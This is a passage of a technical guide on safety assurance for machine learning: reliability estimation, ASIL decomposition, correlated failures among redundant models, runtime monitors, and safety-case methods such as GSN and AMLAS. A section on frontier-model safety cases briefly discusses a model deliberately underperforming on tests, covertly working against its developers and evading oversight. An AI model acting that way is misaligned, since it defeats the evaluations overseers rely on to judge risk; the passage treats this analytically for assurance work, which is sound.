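Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, come closer to measuring what a safety engineer needs. Their target is the probability that the model misclassifies the next random input:

*λ* = ∫ *I*(*x*) Op(*x*) d*x*

*I*(*x*) is 1 if the model gets input *x* wrong and 0 if it gets it right. Op(*x*) is the operational profile, which describes how likely the model is to receive *x* in use. An error on a common input therefore adds more to *λ* than an error on a rare one.

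To estimate *λ*, the assessor approximates the operational profile from data, measures how often the model is wrong in small regions around known examples, and combines the results according to the profile. An output is wrong if it differs from the true label. Dong and colleagues justify this criterion with the example of a classifier that answers "dog" to every input. It is perfectly robust, since no disturbance changes its answer, but it is useless as a classifier.

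Small regions also reduce the work of labelling. Researchers have found that images of different classes in real datasets are much further apart than the size of disturbance that robustness tests normally use, so the assessor can give every slightly altered copy the label of the original. An assessor would have to check that this holds for any dataset the researchers did not study.

The figure for *λ* then becomes part of a wider safety argument. The team identifies hazards, builds fault trees that link them to particular misclassifications, and works backwards from a tolerable accident rate to a limit for each misclassification. If the model exceeds a limit, the team retrains and reassesses it. Where no standard provides a tolerable rate, Dong and colleagues suggest setting one by comparison with human performance. The method resembles Pai's derivation but adds a way to estimate whether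 the finished model meets the requirement.

The operational profile is the weak point. A million-pixel image has too many possible values for anyone to estimate the probability of each, and a training dataset may over-represent conditions that were easy to film. If the profile gives night driving half its true weight, the calculation halves the contribution of night-time errors. Dong and colleagues make the profile an explicit part of the argument, so a reviewer can at least ask where it came from and compare it with records of actual use.

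A designer can also require less reliability from the software. In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini cited British nuclear guidance under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it seemed. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety systems. Testing against a target of one failure in 10,000 demands takes about 30,000 independent demands without a failure.

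## Using monitors and redundancy to ask less of the model

When a model cannot meet a demanding target, engineers usually add simpler parts that can. A pedestrian detector can be allowed to miss people occasionally if another component reliably stops the car. Aviation and automotive standards both let developers apply less rigour to one part when another covers for its failures, but only if the two are unlikely to fail together, which is hard to show for trained models.

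### Splitting an ASIL

ISO 26262 calls its method ASIL decomposition. The rules are in Part 9 of the standard, ISO (2018), which is due for revision and already has a working draft of its successor. A team replaces one safety requirement with two redundant ones and gives them lower levels. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits, in which the letter in brackets records the original level:

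| Original level | Permitted pairs |
|---|---|
| D | C(D) + A(D), B(D) + B(D), or D(D) + QM(D) |
| C | B(C) + A(C), or C(C) + QM(C) |
| B | A(B) + A(B), or B(B) + QM(B) |
| A | A(A) + QM(A) |

The carmaker rated the battery gauge ASIL C because a false reading could leave a car without power on a motorway. It could add a circuit that measures cell voltage and warns the driver in time to pull over. If that circuit meets ASIL C and can prevent the hazard by itself, the network can drop to QM. The network would still improve the range estimate, but safety would no longer depend on it. The carmaker can't also claim that the warning improves controllability, because that would count the same circuit twice.

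Each of the two elements must be able to meet the original requirement alone, and the two must be sufficiently independent. *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) explains that without sufficient independence, both requirements keep the original ASIL. Engineers therefore look for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply or sensor. For redundant learned components, *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) recommends different models, training data and development teams.

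The first condition excludes many perception networks. Werling and colleagues describe a car with separate camera, radar and lidar channels that brakes when at least two of them signal it to. In their example, the system may fail to react to a vehicle partly blocking the lane in no more than 5 × 10⁻⁷ of encounters. No channel can meet that limit alone, so ISO 26262 does not allow the team to lower any of them below ASIL B. Werling and colleagues consider this a limitation of the standard, since the two-of-three vote protects the car from a mistake in one channel. The rule is strict, but it stops a supplier from combining several inadequate parts and declaring the result adequate without knowing how they fail together.

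### Aviation's version

ARP4754B assigns one level to a function and another to each item of hardware or software that carries it out. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, the 2023 revision kept the general principles but moved the detailed assignment steps to ARP4761A and its European counterpart, ED-135. A compliance table that cites only ARP4754B to justify a reduced level is therefore incomplete.

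The 2010 edition gave teams two options when no single development error could cause the failure condition. For a catastrophic condition, the team could develop one part to level A and the others to at least level C, or two parts to level B and any others to at least level C. For a major condition, two parts at level D could replace one at level C. The Runway Sign Classifier's two networks rely on this kind of reduction, following an approach from *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022).

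*ARP-4754A* distinguishes two kinds of independence. Functional independence means that the functions differ, as when an aircraft slows on the runway using both wheel brakes and reverse thrust. It guards against a mistake in a shared requirement. Item development independence means that the items differ in design, which guards against both having the same design mistake. Two networks that detect the same signs have at most the second kind. A reviewer should also ask whether they were trained on the same images, a question that does not arise for hand-written software.

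### Monitors and safe states

A runtime monitor checks a model's outputs while the product is in use. If an output breaks a rule, the monitor triggers a fallback, such as a simpler controller or a controlled stop. The fallback should put the system in a safe state, where it can remain without unacceptable risk.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two systems that compared the outputs of separately written programs. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps. If their outputs differed by too much for too long, the system disconnected, and the crew could land using backup procedures. On railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement between the programs turned the signals red.

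ISO 26262 also lists simpler checks, including range and plausibility checks. Range checks work as well for a trained model as for ordinary code, according to *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*. They will reject a detection of a pedestrian 30 metres tall, but they can't detect a pedestrian the network has missed.

The best monitors use very little information. The ASIL D steering limiter in the earlier lane-keeping example uses no camera, and it usually allows the rest of the function to be rated QM. Its independence is easy to defend because neither fog nor a badly labelled training image can affect it.

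### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Suppose two channels each fail once in 1,000 demands, and the system fails only if both do. If they fail independently, the system's failure probability is

10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

or one in a million. Now suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both. That cause alone gives

0.1 × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴

so the system fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often.

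| Share of failures with a common cause | System failures per million demands |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| 1 in 100 | 11 |
| 1 in 10 | 101 |

A third channel with the same weakness would hardly change the last row, because the shared cause would disable it too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that uses the correlation *ρ* between the two channels' errors:

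P(both fail) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

A correlation of only 0.1 gives the one in 10,000.

Redundancy can greatly reduce the testing needed if the components fail independently. In an example from Werling and colleagues, three sensors miss a pedestrian in 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 encounters. Assuming independence, the estimated failure rate of a two-out-of-three vote is about 1.1 in 100,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the finished car as a black box would take about 100,000 successful stops. But suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, something hides the pedestrian from two sensors at once. The true failure rate would then be about ten times the estimate, and there would be a 90% chance that the 1,000 encounters included no such case.

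Testing whether two channels fail independently cancels most of the reduction in testing that redundancy offers. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one failure in 1,000 has a common cause, a team would need to observe about 3,000 failures of one channel without the other failing. If that channel fails once per 1,000 demands, this takes about three million demands, as many as testing the pair directly against a target of one failure per million. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the reliability that life-critical systems need. The argument for independence therefore has to rest largely on the design, which is why it is better to pair a neural network with a voltage circuit than with another network.

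### Programs that fail together

Knight and Leveson tested whether programmers who work separately make different mistakes. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether radar echoes justify launching an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more.

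Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight versions failed at once. Versions from different universities also failed together. In one shared mistake, programmers who had to check whether three points lay on a straight line forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero.

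Knight and Leveson concluded that calculations which assume independence overstate the benefit of redundancy, but they did not conclude that redundancy is useless. The programs in their experiment were short and most of the programmers had little professional experience, although the version by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other versions.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Among the 48 programs that passed the entry test, failures coincided on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many used the wrong circle in a geometric test, a mistake that appeared in all three programming languages.

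Majority voting among three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. This somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one bad program caused more than half of all the single-program failures, and the other 47 averaged about 173 each. Voting corrects an error made by one of the three programs, but if at least two make the same mistake, the vote gives the wrong answer.

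*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with twelve language models and 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs raised the share of fully correct solutions from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that would have occurred if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from one model, voting achieved less than 30% of the gain that independence would have given.

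### Errors that language models share

The same problem arises when one language model checks another's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

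Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of *k* models is worth when the average correlation between their errors is *φ*:

*k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. Because people can reasonably disagree with the majority, some of the "errors" were not clear mistakes. Still, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time.

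Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and trained simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier it rose slightly. The models' individual error rates also mattered, since a second model that makes more errors can cancel the benefit of making different ones.

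Correlations between pairs of models can also understate how often a whole group fails together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 maths problems. The pairwise correlations predicted that all the models would fail on 2.3% of the problems, but all of them failed on 17 (5.2%), and no vote among them could have produced a right answer to any of those.

These tests used questions that the models often got wrong, so they do not show how strongly two models' errors would correlate if each model failed only once in 1,000 cases. If the correlation were still 0.26 at that rate, both models would fail together about 260 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. A supplier who multiplies two models' error rates should have to provide measurements of how often both fail together on the actual task.

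### A monitor for a pedestrian detector

In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) present a monitor that they say supports ASIL decomposition. Engineers write a safety rule in a formal language, and a tool turns it into a small program that checks the network's outputs. In the paper's test, the rule required the network to detect any pedestrian within 30 metres ahead of the car, with a confidence above 0.8, in at least 90% of frames.

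In 100 difficult scenarios in a driving simulator, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network broke the rule 31 times without giving a warning. The monitor caught 29 of these failures. The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, but this is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.6% per scenario, and a car that made emergency stops that often would itself be dangerous.

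In both failures that the monitor missed, the network had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that error. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a rule against it, but the rule depends on whether the object really is a pedestrian, which the monitor cannot determine from the network's output. The monitor did catch the error when the network lost a pedestrian in glare, because the network had detected that person earlier. If the person had first appeared during the glare, the monitor would have had no earlier detection to compare against.

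This weakens the claim about decomposition. Yang and Wang suggest a monitor at ASIL B for an ASIL D function, but the permitted split would still require the network to meet ASIL B. A monitor that depends on the network's detections also cannot by itself meet the requirement to brake for pedestrians. A separate radar that triggers the brakes would be a more plausible second element. Yang and Wang's monitor is still useful for detecting unstable outputs, and it used less than 0.1% of the processor time the network needed. They tested one network with one kind of rule, and did not report whether the car could stop in time after an alarm.

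### When a monitor cannot carry the load

Some systems cannot easily reach a safe state. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) notes a tacit assumption in the standard that a car is safe once a faulty function switches off. A driverless car on a motorway must keep steering and monitoring the road until it has stopped somewhere safe. Its fallback therefore needs its own perception, and the developer must produce evidence for that too.

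Some outputs are easy to check, such as a borrower's debt ratio, which a few lines of code can verify. Others are as hard to check as to produce. Checking that a summary of a complaint call leaves out nothing important means going through the call again, and a monitor for a pedestrian detector must itself be able to detect pedestrians.

Developers then often turn to a second learned model as the monitor. It may catch many errors, but it has its own operating domain and blind spots, and the measurements above suggest that some of these will overlap with the first model's. It does not justify a lower level of rigour unless the developer can show how often both models fail together. Joint failure rates are even harder to establish when the redundancy is inside one model. *Towards Safety-Compliant Transformer Architectures for Automotive Systems* (Kirchner, Purschke and colleagues, 2026) compares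 separate camera and lidar branches in one network to ASIL decomposition, but the branches feed a shared stage, where a single error could affect everything downstream. The paper reports no test results for the proposal and leaves verifying independence to future work.

### People as monitors

Many designs rely on a person to catch the model's errors. For cars, *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) suggests letting a human intervene as an alternative to splitting the ASIL, because this can improve the controllability rating. The case for a better rating depends on evidence that people will notice the error and respond in time.

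People who see a system's answer first often miss its mistakes. In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists chose the right rating for 82% of the images when the suggestion was right, but for only 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

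If a model is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches 46% of its errors, about one wrong answer in 1,850 cases gets through. An independent channel that failed once in 1,000 demands would let through one wrong answer in a million cases. The catch rate will differ between tasks, so a developer who relies on reviewers needs to measure it.

A bank could do this for its complaint summariser by planting invented facts in 100 summaries and counting how many the staff catch. If they caught 80, the true detection rate would probably lie between 71% and 87%. The staff should not know which summaries contain planted errors and should have their usual workload. An easier test could mislead the bank, as simulator tests for the 737 MAX misled Boeing.

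Reviewers could also judge some cases before seeing the model's answer. This takes longer, but it makes their errors less dependent on the model's. On the sentence task that Kohli used, human annotators working separately scored 5.8 on the measure of independent votes, compared with 2.2 for the nine models.

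## Building the safety case that joins the evidence

A developer who has followed the steps so far may have a hazard assessment, dataset reviews, test results and an argument for an independent monitor. A safety case gives the reasoning that connects these to the claim that the system is acceptably safe.

### Goal Structuring Notation

A safety case for air traffic control may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents, according to *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025). In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of York devised Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) to draw safety arguments as diagrams. The current definition is version 3 of the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

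A goal is a claim, and a solution is a reference to evidence. A strategy explains how a claim follows from smaller ones. The other main elements are context, assumptions and justifications. Here is a short case for the pedestrian detector from the earlier ISO 21448 example:

| Element | Wording | Attached to |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | The detector is acceptably safe for emergency braking | Top of the case |
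| Context | Town driving by day and night, with model version 4 | Goal 1 |
| Strategy | Argue separately about malfunctions, missed pedestrians and false alarms | Goal 1 |
| Goal 2 | The hardware and code meet their ISO 26262 requirements | Strategy |
| Solution | Fault analysis and code test reports | Goal 2 |
| Goal 3 | Without a malfunction, the detector causes at most one dangerous miss per 10 million kilometres | Strategy |
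| Justification | Why the carmaker considers that rate acceptable | Goal 3 |
| Goal 4 | Pedestrians step into the car's path at most once per 10,000 kilometres | Goal 3 |
| Solution | Survey of recorded drives | Goal 4 |
| Goal 5 | The detector misses at most one such pedestrian in 1,000 | Goal 3 |
| Solution | Results of 3,700 staged encounters without a miss | Goal 5 |
| Assumption | The staged encounters resemble those on the road | Goal 5 |
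| Goal 6 | False alarms are rare enough (undeveloped) | Strategy |

The author draws goals 4 and 5 under goal 3 to assert that if both are true, goal 3 must be true. No goal may support itself, even indirectly. Context and assumptions apply to everything below them, while a justification applies only to its own element. A hollow diamond marks goal 6 as undeveloped, so a reader can see that the case is unfinished.

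According to the standard, using GSN does not establish that an argument is true. In this case, the argument depends heavily on the assumption, which in GSN is a statement the author has deliberately left unsupported. Yet Patel and Jung found that a performance target met in clear weather can be missed in rain. The carmaker should turn the assumption into a goal and support it with a comparison of staged and real encounters.

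### Joining evidence from different standards

The fault analysis follows ISO 26262, and the staged encounters follow ISO 21448. A reviewer cannot add an ASIL to a miss rate, because the two have no common unit. In a safety case, each piece of evidence supports its own claim, and the argument explains why the claims together are enough. Evidence from banking practice, such as records of errors in service, could later support or contradict goal 5 in the same way.

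In the NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) define evidence as documents or other products of development accompanied by verifiable statements of fact. Under this definition, a document counts as evidence only when someone states what it proves. Agogino, Brat and colleagues leave open how much evidence is sufficient for a given level of criticality.

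The riskiest gaps are often between standards. Suppose the carmaker ran the staged encounters with the original model on a powerful test computer, then compressed the model for the car. The code test reports cover only the compressed version. Both sets of results could be correct without showing that the compressed model detects pedestrians as well as the original. The safety case needs another claim, that it does, to connect the two sets of results.

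Confidence in the separate claims doesn't carry over to the whole case either. If the carmaker has 95% confidence in goal 4 and 95% in goal 5, it can be sure of only 90% confidence that both hold. That is why the earlier example split the 5% between them. With 20 claims at 95% each, and independent errors, the chance that all are true is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Goal 2 has no probability, because it rests on disciplined development. A supplier who quotes a single percentage for confidence in a whole safety case should have to explain where that figure came from.

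### AMLAS stage by stage

AMLAS, or Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, is a method for building the machine learning part of a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages with 34 artefacts, lettered A to HH. At the end of each stage, the team fills in a GSN argument template with what it has produced.

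| Stage | Task | Main artefacts | Example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which safety requirements the component must meet | Allocated requirements (E) | From 50 metres away, locate pedestrians on or near a crossing |
| 2. Requirements | Translate them into measurable requirements on the model | Model requirements (H); validation results (J) | Position correct to within 5 pixels |
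| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Data requirements (L) and their justification (M); three datasets (N, O, P); validation results (S) | Images in sunlight, cloud, headlights and street lighting |
| 4. Learning | Train candidate models and select one | Development log (U); model (V); internal test results (X) | Why the team chose a particular detection threshold |
| 5. Verification | Test independently on data the developers have not seen | Results (Z); verification log (AA) | How much lens blur the model can tolerate |
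| 6. Deployment | Install the model and test the whole system | Log of erroneous behaviour (DD); integration results (FF) | Return control to the driver if the light is too low |

The data requirements cover relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance. As an example of imbalance, Hawkins and colleagues cite a model for detecting acute kidney failure. Male patients supplied 93.6% of its training data, though doctors would use it for women too. In stage 5, the verification log must record how the team kept the verification data from the developers. The runway sign team could not have truthfully recorded this for its test set, because it repeatedly retrained its network after examining test failures.

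AMLAS starts from the system's safety requirements and explicitly assumes that somebody has allocated them correctly. The safety case for the whole system has to justify this assumption. If a carmaker gets its hazard assessment wrong, as Boeing did for MCAS, it could complete all six AMLAS stages and produce a well-supported argument for the wrong requirements.

Some of the examples also need care. Hawkins and colleagues list neuron coverage tools among possible sources of verification evidence, although they concede that neuron coverage is not strictly analogous to code coverage. Another example uses a majority over several frames to compensate for 80% accuracy per image, which raises the same problem of repeated errors as Pai's No Entry signs.

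*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a useful companion to the guidance because it contains a complete safety case. It applies AMLAS alongside the ISO 21448 process to a pedestrian braking system in a simulator, with a deliberately narrow operating domain. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues later published AMLAS in a peer-reviewed journal article, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (2025), using road sign detection as the example. According to a footnote in that article, the work mainly concerns traditional machine learning, not generative models such as large language models.

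### Extending AMLAS to reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model's own actions determine what it encounters next, so the team can't assemble a fixed training set in advance. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) adapts AMLAS by replacing the three datasets of stage 3 with three plans, for training, internal testing and verification. The verification team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

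The test case is a simulated delivery vehicle. It must reach its destination before running out of energy on at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and hit an obstacle on at most 10% of missions.

| Test | Missions | Reached destination | Average time steps in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' internal test | 1,000 | 60.2% | 15.9 | 7.6% |
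| General verification | 500 | 60.8% | 15.5 | 5.4% |
| Verification starting near the obstacle | 250 | 57.6% | 23.5 | 7.6% |

Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle breaks the first two requirements when it starts near the obstacle, and they advise returning to stage 3. The separate verification plan was useful here because the model had passed the developers' test.

These results don't fully support the conclusions drawn from them, though. A measured success rate of 60.2% over 1,000 missions is compatible with a true rate of 57% to 63%, and 57.6% over 250 missions is compatible with 51% to 64%, so neither test shows whether the vehicle meets the 60% requirement. The unsafe-zone requirement limits the time on each mission, but the table reports only averages, and an average of 15.9 could include many missions above 20.

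The verification team also checked a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle. The printed formulas swap the codes for arriving and colliding, so the first formula requires a collision on at least 60% of missions. The reported results suggest that this is only a misprint. Under AMLAS, a team should justify in writing each translation of a safety requirement into a formal property, and errors like this are a good reason to have someone else read that justification.

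### UL 4600 and Assurance 2.0

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, mainly road vehicles. UL published the first edition in April 2020 and the third in March 2023. The standard requires a safety case and lists the topics it must address, including interaction with people, dependability, maintenance and updates. It also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements taken in service that show whether the safety case's claims still hold. For the pedestrian detector, the carmaker could count how often people step into the car's path and compare the result with goal 4.

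Assurance 2.0, which Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, is a method of reasoning and has no list of topics. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe the five kinds of step it permits. The pedestrian case can illustrate all of them:

- **Concretion** makes a vague claim specific, as when "acceptably safe" becomes a maximum rate of dangerous misses.
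- **Decomposition** splits a claim into parts, such as malfunctions and missed pedestrians.
- **Calculation** derives one number from others, here by multiplying the encounter rate by the miss rate.
- **Substitution** replaces one claim with another, such as a claim about real encounters with one about staged encounters.
- **Evidence incorporation** connects a claim to test results or other evidence.

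Substitution requires the team to explain why the second claim can stand in for the first. Assurance 2.0 calls this supporting statement a side claim. The carmaker would therefore have to defend the unsupported assumption in the GSN version as a claim.

A team could cover every topic in UL 4600 but reason poorly, or reason well under Assurance 2.0 but forget maintenance. Using both would reduce these risks. Chen and colleagues say Assurance 2.0 lacks a standard way to ensure that a case covers everything relevant. Their template divides the work into requirements, testing and operation, and applies six headings from manufacturing quality control to each: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. The headings are helpful prompts, but they can't guarantee completeness.

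### Mapping AMLAS to SCSC-153B

*Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems* (SCSC-153B; Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2022) maps AMLAS to its own guidance, which sets objectives at three levels: the computation, the architecture around it and the whole platform. Unlike AMLAS, the guidance does not prescribe a development process or a form of argument.

AMLAS has 18 objectives across its six stages. The Club compares 12 of them with its own and leaves out the six about building arguments, because it does not dictate the form of an argument. These are some of the matches:

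| AMLAS objective | Closest SCSC-153B objectives | What the match leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Derive safety requirements for the model | Define safe behaviour; state functional and other requirements | Little of substance |
| Write data requirements | Capture the required behaviour in data | A separate set of data requirements |
| Show that the model works on unseen inputs | Measure performance; cover the requirements in verification; handle changes in data | A separate verification stage |
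| Integrate the model safely | Tolerate failed inputs and wrong outputs; pass information to the wider system | Little of substance |

The Club concludes that its guidance suitably covers the topics in AMLAS. This is fair about the topics, but the two documents differ in rigour on the one in the third row. AMLAS requires teams to keep verification data from the developers. SCSC-153B describes verification data as a separate, "possibly overlapping" dataset that a team may use for independent assurance. A developer could follow the Club's description, reuse some test images for verification and fail the AMLAS requirement.

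The mapping also checks only for AMLAS topics missing from SCSC-153B, not for SCSC-153B objectives missing from AMLAS. The Club makes a similar comparison with UL 4600, but uses a draft from October 2019. It warns that complying with one document does not guarantee compliance with the other. A supplier who cites that comparison today should repeat it against the third edition of UL 4600.

### Safety cases for the most capable models

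The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, has worked with outside researchers on safety case templates for general-purpose models. Goemans and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, set out an inability argument for cyberattacks. The developer argues that the model can't give attackers enough help to create an unacceptable risk:

1. Identify who might use the model for an attack, and how.
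2. Choose test tasks that represent the difficult parts of those attacks.
3. Define the test conditions, including the tools and assistance the model gets.
4. Run the tests and argue from the model's failures to the original claim.

The choice of tasks matters most. Failing a task that is easier than the real attack is good evidence of inability, but a model could fail a harder task and still help a real attacker. The developer must also try hard to draw out the model's abilities, because a poor prompt or missing tool can make a capable model look incapable. A model that recognised the test and deliberately underperformed would also undermine the argument.

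Testing only a small number of attempts can also mislead. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding on each independent attempt. A test of 100 attempts would record no successes about 90% of the time, but an attacker who could make 5,000 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. The safety case therefore has to cover how many attempts an attacker could make and whether the attacker could recognise a success.

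An inability argument stops working once the model gains the ability. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had dangerous knowledge about weapons. A developer in this position needs a different argument. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) uses testers' estimates of the effort it takes to evade a model's safeguards to calculate how far the safeguards would reduce misuse. Researchers at the Institute have sketched a case that a model is honest, based on training it through debate.

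Developers have published parts of such cases. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind made an inability argument about the risk of models covertly working against their developers. They ran five tests of whether a model could get around oversight and 11 of whether it understood its own situation, and no model they tested showed concerning levels of either ability. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report in which it judged the risk of sabotage by its models to be very low but not completely negligible.

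In late 2026, most of the safety documents developers published were still system cards, which report a model's test results, and risk reports, which argue from such results in prose. Readers can look in these documents for the same elements as in a GSN diagram: the exact claim, the model version, the assumptions and the evidence for each step. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers who sign it to give regulators a report justifying their judgment that a model's risks are acceptable. Developers need not publish these reports in full, so the public documents may understate the work they have done.

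### Confirmation bias and defeaters

Nancy Leveson criticised safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), arguing that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for supporting evidence and overlook evidence against it. She would rather have engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

Supporters of safety cases have partly accepted this. Assurance 2.0 and version 3 of the GSN standard both provide for defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt a claim or the argument for it. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim. For goal 5, this could be a log of the detector missing three of 500 pedestrians at night. An undercutting defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, such as the discovery that every person in the staged encounters wore a bright jacket.

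The team must answer each defeater, change the system or the claim, or openly accept the remaining risk. This partly achieves what Leveson wanted, because it gives people a reason to look for problems. The effect depends on who writes the defeaters. If the people who write the safety case also choose which doubts to record, they may choose the ones they can already answer.

### Paperwork without inquiry

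On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had prepared a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, after some 30 years in service, and had treated the case as a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

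He proposed keeping safety cases but calling them "risk cases" and making them shorter, easier to understand and closer to the work of the people who operate the aircraft. The developer of a popular AI model faces the same danger, because it may take millions of satisfied users as proof of safety. Chen and colleagues note that teams sometimes use GSN to document decisions they have already made. A reviewer can ask what the team changed in the product because of the case. If nothing changed, the team may have written the case after making the decision.

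### Whether safety cases make systems safer

Leveson also complained that most papers on safety cases explained how to write one or gave opinions, without measuring whether safety cases worked. The evidence is still weak. Industries that require safety cases also have inspectors, redundancy and trained operators, so it is hard to separate the effects.

DO-178C has the same problem, since its good safety record does not show how much each objective contributed, so neither approach has an advantage on this point. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that writing an argument can expose gaps, as it did for the LED classifier. Finding out whether a checklist would have exposed the same gaps at lower cost would require a controlled comparison.

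### Language models as reviewers

Because large cases take so long to read, researchers have tried using language models to review them. Yu and colleagues gave four assurance cases, as text, to four models from 2024 and 2025, and asked for a score and suggested improvements on each of four criteria. Repeated runs with three styles of prompt produced 960 reviews.

Some of the comments were useful. In a safety case for a drug infusion pump, DeepSeek-R1 noticed that the claim "Overinfusion is mitigated" had no supporting evidence. But all four models sometimes made things up, including references to nonexistent elements. They also failed to list every duplicated label, which an ordinary program could do reliably.

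The models' average scores looked similar, but the models agreed little on individual cases. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance, and found values from −0.16 to 0.15. They conclude that people are still needed to refine the reviews. One researcher graded all 960 reviews. There was no list of known flaws to grade them against, so the study does not show what share of the real problems the models found.

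Human experts disagree too. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2025) analysed two experts' ratings of how well about 170 AI-written defeaters explained what was wrong, where and why. The defeaters were for a car's cruise control and a protection system at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Kappa for pairs of raters never exceeded 0.442. For the reasons given in the cruise control defeaters, the experts agreed 56% of the time, slightly less than the 57% expected by chance. Both gave most of those reasons the top score, which makes chance agreement high and kappa a harsh measure.

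Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to predict the ratings. It averaged 0.84 on F1, an accuracy score with a maximum of 1. But they trained it on defeaters that the two experts had rated the same, which are probably easier to judge. A program can also reproduce ratings consistently even if the ratings are wrong.

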